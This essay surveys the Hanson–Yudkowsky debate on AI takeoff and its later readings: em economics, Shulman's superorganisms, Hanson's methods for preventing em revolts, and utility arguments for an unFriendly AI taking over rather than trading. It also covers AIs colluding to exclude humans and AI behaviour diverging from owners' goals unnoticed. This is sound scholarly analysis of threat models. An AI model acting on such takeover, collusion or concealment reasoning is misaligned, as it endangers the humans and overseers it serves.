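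On this account no firm gets far ahead unnoticed, but Miller feared a race between states. The American and Chinese militaries might both prefer to go slowly, yet each would gain by taking huge risks whatever the other did. Hanson replied that there need not be a race to win, a point he developed in a later post, "Total Tech Wars". Miller suggested he ask what John von Neumann, who had advocated a first strike on the Soviet Union, would do.

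### The price of an em's work

Hanson called Shulman's argument "a basic economic confusion". He argued that selling ems would make a firm rich, but that wealth doesn't necessarily help anyone find new ways to get richer, and other wealthy firms can pay for research too. Yudkowsky answered that ems would be doing the research, so the firm with the cheapest ems would get the cheapest research. Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost, the value a resource would have had in its best alternative use.

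Suppose the leading firm spends $10 an hour to run an em engineer and can rent it out for $50. If it keeps the em for its own research, it pays the $10 and gives up $40 of profit, so the hour effectively costs it $50, the same as a rival would pay to rent the em. Yudkowsky objected that the leader would be getting ems "wholesale instead of retail" and that this advantage would snowball. Hanson replied that if buying wholesale from yourself were such an advantage, firms would join large cooperatives to do it, whereas conglomerates usually become more efficient when they break up.

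Hanson's reply is right if the leader can rent out as many ems as it likes at $50, but not if the leader is the only supplier. Suppose customers would buy a million hours a day at $50, or 1.2 million at $40. Selling the extra 200,000 hours would cut revenue from $50 million to $48 million, so the leader would rather not sell them. It can use them for research at $10 each while its rivals pay $50. Shulman relied on such a monopoly. He said that only the leading project would know how to make cost-effective ems, and would lose this control if it sold the technology. The wholesale advantage therefore depends on secrecy, so Hanson's expectation that the secrets would leak is a stronger objection than opportunity cost.

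Yudkowsky pointed out that many information companies keep their source code private and sell services instead. A commenter replied that the inventor of a very general tool gives up a lot by keeping it private. If ten thousand kinds of business could use ems, the inventor would need far longer to start them all than to let existing firms adopt ems simultaneously in exchange for a share.

Miller, an economist, agreed with Hanson about finance. In his example, firm A has a cost-effective em and firm B needs a lot of time and capital to develop one. If investors expect B to make a profit in the long run, they will lend it all the money it wants, so A's larger earnings give it no financial advantage. Michael Vassar replied that the two firms would compete for the same limited supply of computers and experts, and that A could outbid B. The market for cheap mental labour is so large that an em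 company might exhaust some of the inputs it needed, whereas early carmakers could never have bought up the world's steel. Another reader pointed out that a firm able to borrow without limit can't be outbid.

Shulman answered that lenders have to expect repayment. If a firm borrowed to carry out an intelligence explosion and succeeded, no court could force it to repay, so its creditors would have to trust its honour. Borrowing also can't make up for lost time. If A has a six-month lead and its ems run at a thousand times human speed, each can do 500 years of thinking before B catches up. Borrowing would help B much more if A's ems were as slow as Miller expected the first ones to be.

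### Eviction and obedience

Shulman's second post, "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", described a problem with Hanson's scenario. Competition would push em wages down until they barely covered the cost of hardware, and owners would evict any em that could no longer pay. Shulman imagined millions of copies of one programmer, Alice, running in a Google server farm. A new programming language makes their skill obsolete, and copies of Bob, who knows the new language, offer to do the work for less. Knowing that Google will soon delete them all, the Alices might turn to politics or violence, and many other ems who expected the same fate might join them.

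If they succeed, the owners lose their wealth. Shulman argued that if the owners can make whole lineages accept death, a government could use the same control over ems to take over the world.

Hanson's reply, "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap", denied that his scenario required such obedience. People with ordinary personalities, he wrote, have accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of unproductive old people in many poor cultures, most of which were not totalitarian. Owners might have to offer ems a retirement, perhaps as immortals in a cheap, slow virtual reality. He also suggested several ways to prevent revolts:

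- install hardware that can track and disable a body due for repossession;
- introduce new versions gradually, so that rebels find it hard to agree on a time;
- keep copies that will become obsolete together on separate hardware;
- train copies of one person in several skills, so that the lineage outlives any one of them;
- use ems with no history of revolting, even in simulations;
- let other copies of the same mind own the hardware and pull the plug.

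Hardware that disables ems would be as useful to a dictator as to a landlord, but gradual replacement and the use of separate hardware prevent revolts by making it hard for ems to act together. A takeover by copies also requires them to act together, so Hanson could consistently expect that owners would prevent revolts but be unable to raise a united army. Shulman asked how likely it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead would gain control of the world. Hanson gave no figure, and compared the worry to fears that less internet privacy would make the United States totalitarian. Shulman said he had a detailed model, but that explaining it would take several posts.

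They also disagreed about what would restrain the winner. Hanson had written that self-interest would discourage the powerful from "capricious devastation", as it always had. He took one of Shulman's comments to mean that a leading power would benefit from killing everyone else and taking all the natural resources. He said Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants" and asked whether any social scientist found the claims plausible. Miller said yes, and gave the example of ten people on an island with limited food, where one might live longest by killing the other nine. Shulman replied that Hanson had misread him. He had meant that self-interest might not restrain the winner, because the powerful gain by trading with or taxing other people only while those people's work is worth more than it costs to keep them alive. He expected most winners to begin by disarming everyone else,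 and to kill only to stop rivals from developing the same abilities.

Hanson thought that ems were no more likely to cause war than most technologies that undercut competitors on price. A reader named Tim replied in the comments on Overcoming Bias that information technology favours whoever comes first, because customers get locked in and a firm can keep a program secret by running it only on its own servers. Hanson wanted a reason to think these effects would be much stronger for ems. He also remarked that his critics objected mostly to his social science, and that nobody had accused him of misusing or ignoring "optimization abstractions".

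### Whether copies would act as one

Hanson doubted from the start that the copies would stay united. He expected firms to scan people who stayed sane as ems and could earn high wages, and he thought such people were unlikely to be "pathologically loyal". He pointed out that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. Even a perfect copy need not share the original's aims in the way Shulman's argument required. For example, two copies of a selfish person would each want to be the one that survives.

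Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, tried to show how copies could overcome this. He defined a superorganism as a group of related ems whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. An em that cares about psychological similarity might see being deleted and replaced with a copy saved the night before as no worse than forgetting a night out. He cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. It is easier for an em to care about its own future copy than about a sibling copy, but an em that is about to make two copies and cares equally about both has a reason to train them to care about each other.

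Such groups would have a competitive advantage. They could save an em at its most alert, make a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards, which Shulman thought might multiply output severalfold. They would also be more dangerous in war. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. Members of a self-interested population would each face a 90% chance of death, whereas a superorganism could use the spoils to replace its lost copies and would only need to prefer victory with heavy losses to peace.

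Hanson replied in his Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs* that evolution and human organizations have produced strong loyalty on small scales, such as a team or a firm, but much less in a nation or the world. He argued that keeping a large group's values the same might take a lot of resources. Constantly replacing ems with fresh copies of a single original would also slow innovation, because the em with the best average performance may be much worse at each job than a specialist. He thought that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains with fewer resources, and that ems with the same training would coordinate only "a bit better".

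The knowledge lost when ems are replaced with earlier copies is a serious problem for the takeover Shulman described in 2008. His ems have to learn to do research, but what they learn may change their loyalties. Restoring an earlier copy preserves loyalty but erases whatever the em has since learnt and not written down. Shulman had proposed that earlier versions test how learning affected the values of later ones. Twins and political factions are weak evidence against this proposal, since no twin can inspect the other's brain or restore last week's version of it. Hanson's argument about scale is also stronger against a permanent world order than against a project that has to hold together for a few months.

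The argument from copying doesn't depend on a human brain, and in a January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied it to any intelligent software that could do most human work. In his paper, he also suggested that rivals could use copying to keep a treaty. Two states that distrusted each other could staff joint inspection teams with ems that each side trusted, and regularly restore them to an earlier saved state so that they took no secrets home. He thought such agreements might eventually unite the world without any one project beating the rest.

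## Where utility functions and agents enter the debate

Shulman's ems have human motives because they are copies of people, while a hand-coded AI could have almost any goals. Yudkowsky's research was on "Friendly AI", and whether an AI was Friendly depended on its terminal values, the things it pursues for their own sake. In his comments on "Friendliness Factors" he wrote that a mind in a dominant position would treat people badly under many goal systems, but not if its terminal values "assign low utilities to making people unhappy". He is using utilities here to describe how an AI behaves once it has won.

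In the same thread he mentioned "ambition" as a goal that could affect who wins, observing that competitors who somehow don't want a superior position probably won't achieve one. But he listed it among factors that other people tended to emphasize.

### Having the option to take over

Two weeks later, in "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky defined a "winner-take-all" technology as one that tends to leave some local group or machine with the option of becoming a singleton. "Singleton" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making entity at the top. Examples include a superintelligence that kept nanotechnology to itself, a world government with its own army, and a galaxy-wide computer system that 80% of the population could control by voting. Yudkowsky stressed that his definition left open whether anyone would take the option and what they would do with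 it.

He had described three possibilities the day before. Technology might advance smoothly enough that nobody pulls far ahead, even if nobody shares anything. It might advance more steeply, so that a leader stays level with the others if it shares and comes to dominate them if it doesn't. Or it might contain cliffs, so that after years of sharing, one participant makes a further discovery that suddenly lets it take over the world. He thought nanotechnology was probably steep and AI had cliffs. On a steep path, the outcome depends on whether the participants want to share, but at a cliff, sharing doesn't prevent one of them from gaining the option to take over, regardless of what they want.

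Yudkowsky's fullest statement about an AI's values is in "What I Think, If Not Why", a list of his positions posted on 11 December without supporting arguments. In what he considered the default case, researchers with shallow insight build an AI that improves itself haphazardly. Its changes make it more capable overall, but some may shift its values. Eventually it becomes smart enough to guarantee that further changes will preserve its values, and whatever values it has by then stay fixed forever. A Friendly AI would have this guarantee from the start and keep it through a billion changes. The guarantee would cover the criterion the AI uses to search for actions, not the effects of those actions on the world.

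In the default case, the AI starts improving itself before its values are stable. Each version might have a utility function, but no single function describes the AI throughout its growth. Yudkowsky therefore could not have thought that an AI needed stable goals before it could improve itself.

### What directs the improvement

A takeoff may still seem to need an agent, because something has to keep the optimizer working on its own design when it could work on countless other things. An AI with goals would have a reason to improve itself, since more ability helps with almost any goal. Self-improvement would then be an instrumental goal, one worth pursuing for the sake of other goals. Yudkowsky referred Hanson to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had argued that self-modifying AIs tend by default to become expected utility maximizers.

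But people can also provide the direction, as Lenat did when he built EURISKO to work on its own heuristics. Programmers could ask a system for better versions of itself, test them, keep the best and repeat. The system would not need any goals outside the task.

This answer is strongest early in a takeoff, when people still choose the tasks, buy the computers and fix whatever breaks. If a system goes through thousands of versions in a week, nobody can approve each one. The system has to choose its own next step and plan around obstacles, so it makes sense to call it an agent. An agent in this sense need not have chosen its own target, and it may be many programs working together instead of one mind. It also need not choose consistently between gambles, as it would if it had a utility function.

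A machine can become very capable without taking over the world. A takeover also requires someone or something to decide on it and keep to the plan. The owners of UberTool could do this with tools that have no goals, and Shulman's government could do it with loyal ems. If no human gives the order, the machine must have a goal that a takeover would serve, and its parts must work together towards that goal. The AI therefore needs goals of its own for the claim that it would take over against everyone's wishes, but not for the claim that one AI project could become able to take over the world.

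Hanson separated the two claims when he summarized Yudkowsky's position in "Stuck In Throat" on 30 November. He wrote that people could not contain an AI much smarter than themselves, that "if it wants to it will take over the world", and that nobody would know what it wanted without careful proof. He agreed that if nobody could stop others from building such an AI, the only reasonable strategy was to build a friendly one first. He found it hardest to believe that an AI could get smart in much less time than one team's usual lead over another.

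### Trading or taking over

Hanson had argued in "Total Tech Wars" that people can cause a conflict by expecting one. In a total war, as he defined it, each side believes that the other will accept nothing but complete victory and that one side's gain is always the other's loss. Each therefore refuses to cooperate and puts everything into growth and fighting, perhaps for years before anyone fires a shot. Almost any new technology helps some people more than others, so people could describe almost any of them in terms of total war. Hanson wanted a special reason to describe AI or ems that way.

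Yudkowsky answered by describing an unFriendly AI that has just gained a decisive lead. It could share its technology and trade, which would be worth 10 "utilons", or units of utility, or it could take over the universe, which would be worth 1,000. He expected it to take over "as a matter of simple decision theory". The next day he wrote that AIs built to make paperclips or sort pebbles would choose the same way, and would use all available matter, including the atoms in people, "in service of their utility function". Hanson replied that an AI that saw itself in a total war would certainly fight, but that Yudkowsky still hadn't defined "unfriendly".

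An explicit utility maximizer has now entered the debate, although the AI's lead is already given when it makes its choice. If the takeover is certain to succeed, it matters only that 1,000 is greater than 10. If the attempt might fail, the sizes of the figures matter too. If failure is worth nothing, the AI should attack when its chance of winning is above 1% for a success worth 1,000 utilons, or above 50% for one worth 20.

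An AI that always wants more paperclips could plausibly gain far more by taking over than by trading, since the universe contains far more metal than any trading partner would sell. An AI that wants to keep one button pressed might gain little from a second galaxy. Yudkowsky called such minds satisficers and thought them less of a threat to competitors. They would take over only if they knew they could win, or if they expected someone to threaten the button unless they had sole control.

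Yudkowsky also asked Hanson for a "line of retreat", a plan for what to do if a winner-take-all technology was coming. Hanson said that in a total war he would fight for himself or for those who most shared his values, and that he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition. Yudkowsky found this strange. He had expected Hanson to look for a way to avoid the war, and he thought a good singleton might be one.

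He thought the horrible future was one with no central authority, where many powers waste resources on defence and race one another to seize the stars. Hanson had described that race himself in a paper on "burning the cosmic commons", but he thought trying to prevent it could also do harm. He compared an AI project to a person stepping on an ant. The person may not think of it as war, though the ant might, and a person who announces the plan and underestimates the ant could get badly hurt. If new AIs can't easily take over the world, projects that say they intend to could start serious conflicts needlessly.

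### What competition would select for

Hanson used utility functions too. In "Evolved Desires", on 5 December, he wrote that the future would be, roughly, either a singleton or a competition. In a competition, some ways of surviving and reproducing spread at the expense of others, so theorists can work out what the survivors will want. For example, a parent shares only half its genes with a child and soon becomes too old to reproduce, so sexual reproduction favours creatures that value resources a generation from now only half as much as resources today. Creatures that copy themselves whole don't discount the future in this way.

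Hanson was mainly interested in risk, because he wanted to answer the claim that evolved powers would fight terrible wars over the solar system. He argued that selection makes creatures careful about risks that affect their whole lineage at once. Suppose that each year a lineage can either grow by 10% or stake everything on a coin toss, which triples its resources on heads and cuts them to a quarter on tails. The toss multiplies resources by 1.625 on average. But a lineage that gets ten heads and ten tails in twenty years ends with less than 6% of its original resources, while a cautious lineage has 6.7 times its original resources. Average growth among the gamblers is still about 16,000-fold, because a few extremely lucky lineages hold nearly all the gains. After enough years, almost every gambling lineage has fallen behind the cautious ones. The lineages that keep up act as if they were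 maximizing the logarithm of their resources each year.

Carl Shulman thought instead that the winners would value resources in direct proportion. To such a lineage, a 1% chance of owning everything is as good as sharing everything equally with 99 others. This difference in utility functions could determine whether lineages fight or share. Suppose a lineage holds 1% of the solar system and can either keep it or fight for the rest, knowing that defeat would leave it with a millionth. If it values resources proportionally, it fights whenever its chance of winning is above about 1%. A lineage with base-10 logarithmic utility values everything at 0, a hundredth at −2 and a millionth at −6. Its expected value of fighting with a chance *p* of winning is −6(1 − *p*), so it fights only if *p* is more than two-thirds. The two lineages rank the outcomes in the same order, but they choose differently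 when the chance of winning is between about 1% and two-thirds.

Shulman objected that the last battle for the solar system would be unlike the repeated risks that had shaped earlier creatures. Hanson doubted that evolution could have prepared anyone for a last battle, since there had been none before. He also offered a mathematical argument that the final battle made no difference. If *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the factors by which a lineage's resources grow in successive periods, and *U* is how much it values its final total, he wrote

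*U*(*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ) = *u*(*r*₁) + *u*(*r*₂) + … + *u*(*r*ₙ),

and claimed that for a wide range of *U*, including the proportional kind, the value *u* of each period's growth approaches a logarithm. But this equation holds for all growth factors only if *U* is already logarithmic, because logarithms are what turn multiplication into addition. A creature that values its final total proportionally should accept the coin toss every year, since an average of 16,000 is better than 6.7. The evolutionary argument about which lineages survive doesn't depend on this step, but the argument about what a far-sighted AI would prefer does.

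Yudkowsky accepted that repeated choices of this kind would lead to logarithmic behaviour. He pointed out that if creatures with different final values all behave alike, evolution cannot favour one of them. Hanson ended with weaker claims. He wrote that it wasn't obvious that evolution would produce creatures that care about the final outcome, or that these would be neutral about risk. Even such creatures would have to be fairly confident that a particular battle was the last. None of this applies to a takeoff in which one AI leaves its competitors behind within weeks, because competition has no time to shape that AI's values.

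### Whether AIs would keep humans in the bargain

If many AIs advance together, their goals matter more directly. In "Wrapping Up", on 7 December, Hanson argued that large-scale human cooperation depends on institutions such as property rights, and on a general dislike of risk and wasteful fighting. He compared AI developers to pit bull owners and argued that society should let them raise dangerous creatures only if they or their insurers can pay for any damage, which would give them a reason to test for harm and to slow down when necessary. He expected ems to leave humans alone because exterminating humans would endanger the institutions that kept the peace among ems.

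Yudkowsky answered that it was much easier to argue that no AI would outrun the others than that AIs as a group wouldn't outrun humans. AIs with no innate concern for people could all gain by excluding slow, defenceless, unproductive humans from the system. He had warned in November that several unFriendly AIs might reach a compromise, take off at the same time and "eat the biosphere". He thought AIs would be better at such agreements than selfish humans, because an AI could watch all its investments at once and inspect its advisers' source code.

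Hanson thought it would be hard for AIs to exterminate one group and still preserve the institutions that protected the rest. He also asked why an AI that nobody had designed to be friendly should be "really genuinely selfish". This directly challenged Yudkowsky's assumptions about what AIs would want, but the two men did not pursue it for long. In "Two Visions Of Heritage", Hanson added that future powers would probably enforce limited rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, to keep peace among themselves. Even an unproductive survivor from today could then live comfortably on a tiny share of a vast economy.

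By this point, the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky has shifted from speed and locality to whether AIs that could safely ignore humans would have a motive to keep their promises to them. Hanson's argument depends on the claim that a threat to one group's property threatens everyone's, so it weakens if AIs can easily agree on a rule that protects only AIs.

### The complaint about opaque agents

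On 8 December, in "True Sources of Disagreement", Yudkowsky objected to "a lot of opaque agents running around" in Hanson's models. He pictured these agents as little black boxes, much like people but cheaper to build, teach and run. He thought the models left out the most important possibility, that somebody might open a box and make the mind inside larger, faster or better designed.

He argued that these changes have very different effects from adding more minds. A chimpanzee's brain is a quarter the volume of a human's, but four chimpanzees don't equal one human. Hanson replied that he had explicitly discussed communities of faster ems, and that any model for forecasting world trends must leave out a great deal about minds.

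Hanson answered more fully the next day in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* (Hanson 2008). He found the complaint odd, since people usually accuse economists of assuming too little humanity. Economists often start with people who are selfish, immortal, all-knowing and error-free, just as physicists start with frictionless surfaces. Economists add realism only where it affects the answer, so to a first approximation they can't tell whether the agents in their models are humans or AIs. To model AIs more accurately, he suggested letting the agents copy themselves, save backups, run at different speeds, and buy and sell parts of their minds. They might also reveal how their minds work to prove that they are honest or will keep a commitment.

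Yudkowsky replied that the models still left out how AIs could expand and redesign their own brains, but he did not object to treating AIs as agents. Apart from that omission, he said, "AIs are more like economic agents than humans are". Hanson answered that the trade in mind parts already covered expansion and redesign, and that the whole debate had been about how easily such parts could be improved and how much they would help.

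The model makes it possible to discuss improvement in economic terms, but it assumes a market in mind parts. Such a market requires parts that fit more than one mind and owners willing to sell them. Yudkowsky expected AIs to have very different designs, and a project close to taking over the world would have a strong reason not to sell. The model therefore assumes much of what Hanson had to show about locality.

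A reader of *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* sympathized with Hanson over the irony of the complaint but thought he was too casual about the change from humans to self-modifying AIs. The reader wanted extremely strong arguments before relying on old property rights to protect humans from entities with unknown motives.

### What Hanson accepted in 2008

Hanson made a few remarks that could have become an attack on the agent framing. In a post about Cyc, Lenat's collection of hand-entered knowledge, he wrote that it was hard to see how such a system could be very dangerous if all it did was draw conclusions and ask questions. Yudkowsky agreed that Cyc was harmless, but because he thought it understood almost nothing. Hanson then defended Cyc's kind of knowledge by saying that "conversation is action", which makes it harder to treat a system that talks to people as purely passive. In "The Bad Guy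 Bias", he suggested that people worry too much about evil alien intent compared with unintended catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that people kept asking him about terrorists building an AI when they should have been trying to understand how well-meaning projects go wrong.

Hanson objected much more strongly to the idea of one group choosing the goals of an all-powerful AI. In "Two Visions Of Heritage" he called the result "a God to rule us all" and contrasted it with his own picture, in which abilities and values change gradually through competition. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would welcome that change. He wrote that if almost no future agent shares your utility function, you should expect the future to contain very little that you value. Hanson gave the example of ems, who might be only mildly upset at dying if other recent copies of them were still alive, and said this didn't seem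 terrible to him. The utility function in this exchange is that of the person judging the future, and it isn't used to explain how a machine came to rule that future.

Yudkowsky answered the charge about gods by saying that programmers should not give a Friendly AI their own values. The AI, he said, should work out what the whole human species would want on reflection and act on whatever had the most coherent support. Hanson said that adopting this procedure was still a choice, and that many people would see being put under its control as an act of war. Yudkowsky compared himself to someone who divides a pie into equal shares. Such a person does value fairness, he wrote, but is not on the same moral level as someone who takes the whole pie.

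Their last exchange of the year, under "Not Taking Over the World", makes Hanson's position clearer. Yudkowsky asked him what he would do with unlimited power. Yudkowsky ruled out the excuse that an AI would have interests of its own, because someone with enough skill could build "a nonsentient device that just gave you things". Hanson imagined a dozen people around a ring of power. He said he would take the ring if he thought he would use it better than whoever was about to grab it, and then he would think very carefully and ask for advice. Hanson also commented that he approved of Yudkowsky's working on such plans. He objected only that if too many people overestimated the chance of needing them, other important scenarios would get too little attention.

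Hanson mostly did not attack the agent framing in 2008. He usually granted that an AI with a decisive lead could have goals and carry them out, but he doubted that one project could get so far ahead, and he distrusted the ambition to rule. In "Wrapping Up" he called locality "the real sticking point".

### Hanson's later criticism

By 2023 Hanson had added agency to his list of doubts. In *AI risk again*, written after ChatGPT caused a new wave of concern, Hanson (2023) listed what would have to be true for one small AI venture to explode past the rest of the world. The venture would have to make an extremely powerful innovation and stop others from using it during the explosion. Its system would have to be far smarter in almost every important area and extremely good at managing its own huge internal coordination problems. The system would also have to be an agent that made plans and pursued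 its own goals, rather than a "mere tool". For a disaster to follow, its behaviour would then have to diverge from its owners' goals without their noticing in time.

Hanson states the condition about agency in only one sentence and doesn't argue for it separately. He spends more of the essay on how rare such large innovations are and on the problem of control. On control, he compares future AI systems to the managers of firms, who already take some of the gains that should go to owners and customers. He thinks people could tolerate AIs taking two or four times as much, or an occasional venture suffering something like a coup, provided that each venture was only a small part of the world. This argument allows for AIs whose goals conflict with their owners', but, as in 2008, it depends on no single AI being large enough to dominate.

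Hanson's own UberTool story, about a company whose tools had no goals, suggests that an explosion in power alone would not require his new condition. The condition applies much better to the claim that the machine itself would turn against its owners. He seems to have seen that agency was not the only obstacle. In a note added on 7 March, he accepted that a program that predicts text could also produce actions, but said that such a system still couldn't explode in power without great skill at designing and testing new systems.

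Readers on the forum LessWrong argued about the distinction in *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*. One thought that a powerful search for solutions was dangerous even without an agent, because it could produce detailed plans with harmful steps and someone would eventually let a machine carry them out. Another said that Hanson had overlooked mesa-optimizers, trained systems that have learnt to search for ways to reach some objective. This reader added that asking a tool to predict what an agent would do creates an agent inside the tool. A third thought this could easily happen in language models but objected to claiming it of tools in general. The first point seems the most damaging to Hanson's condition, because people can supply the actions that a tool lacks, but it still depends on people, who are slow and may refuse.

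Commenters also returned to the question of whether a takeoff would be local. Hanson had written that in past revolutions large parts of the world grew together, and one commenter replied that each had started in a small place. This commenter estimated that the first began with a few thousand people in East Africa, the second with between 100,000 and a million in Mesopotamia, and the third with a few million in Britain. Even the smallest of these groups was much larger than the single AI project debated in 2008, and two of them were whole societies.

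Hanson also questioned the expectation that AIs will be hostile. In "What Are Reasonable AI Fears?", an April 2023 essay that Panickssery (2023) excerpted, he asked why people were so willing to "other" AIs, and blamed partly prejudice and partly fear of change. This criticism applies even if AIs become full agents.

### Later readings of the argument

The mathematician Olle Häggström found feedback, not goals, at the centre of Yudkowsky's case. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (Häggström 2013), he identified the positive feedback from recursive self-improvement as the main reason Yudkowsky predicted an intelligence explosion. He thought the two men differed most in how they reasoned. Hanson preferred to extend past trends, while Yudkowsky combined explanations of how things work to predict what nobody had yet seen. Häggström leaned towards Yudkowsky through most of the book. (He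 also judged its long summary of the debate by Kaj Sotala competent and fair, but thought it added very little.)

Häggström was less sure about Engelbart. If writing takes up 2% of research and the work an AI does in its own brain takes up 90%, a perfect word processor would speed up research by about 2%, and a perfect AI brain would speed it up tenfold. The remaining 10% would then limit the speed of research. Häggström asked whether this was a difference in kind. The AI might escape that limit by improving the remaining work too, but he wondered why the same argument didn't apply to word processors. He wasn't certain that Yudkowsky had answered this. The problem is about which parts of research an improvement affects, so it would be the same whether or not the machine had goals.

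Eric Drexler, whose ideas about nanotechnology Hanson had criticized during the debate, later argued that recursive improvement needs no self-improving agent. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes AI research as a set of tasks that developers can automate with separate services. One service might design a model and another might test it, and the results would improve both services. Progress could accelerate sharply this way without any service needing to pursue a goal beyond its own task.

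Utility functions matter more in arguments about why a powerful AI would be dangerous. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* considers one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree to make red cubes. But if each project might fail for lack of energy, and each person will do anything to improve their own project's chances, they will compete for every source of energy. A system can tend to make things red in many situations without being this single-minded. For example, it might paint whatever people put in front of it without ever trying to acquire a power station.
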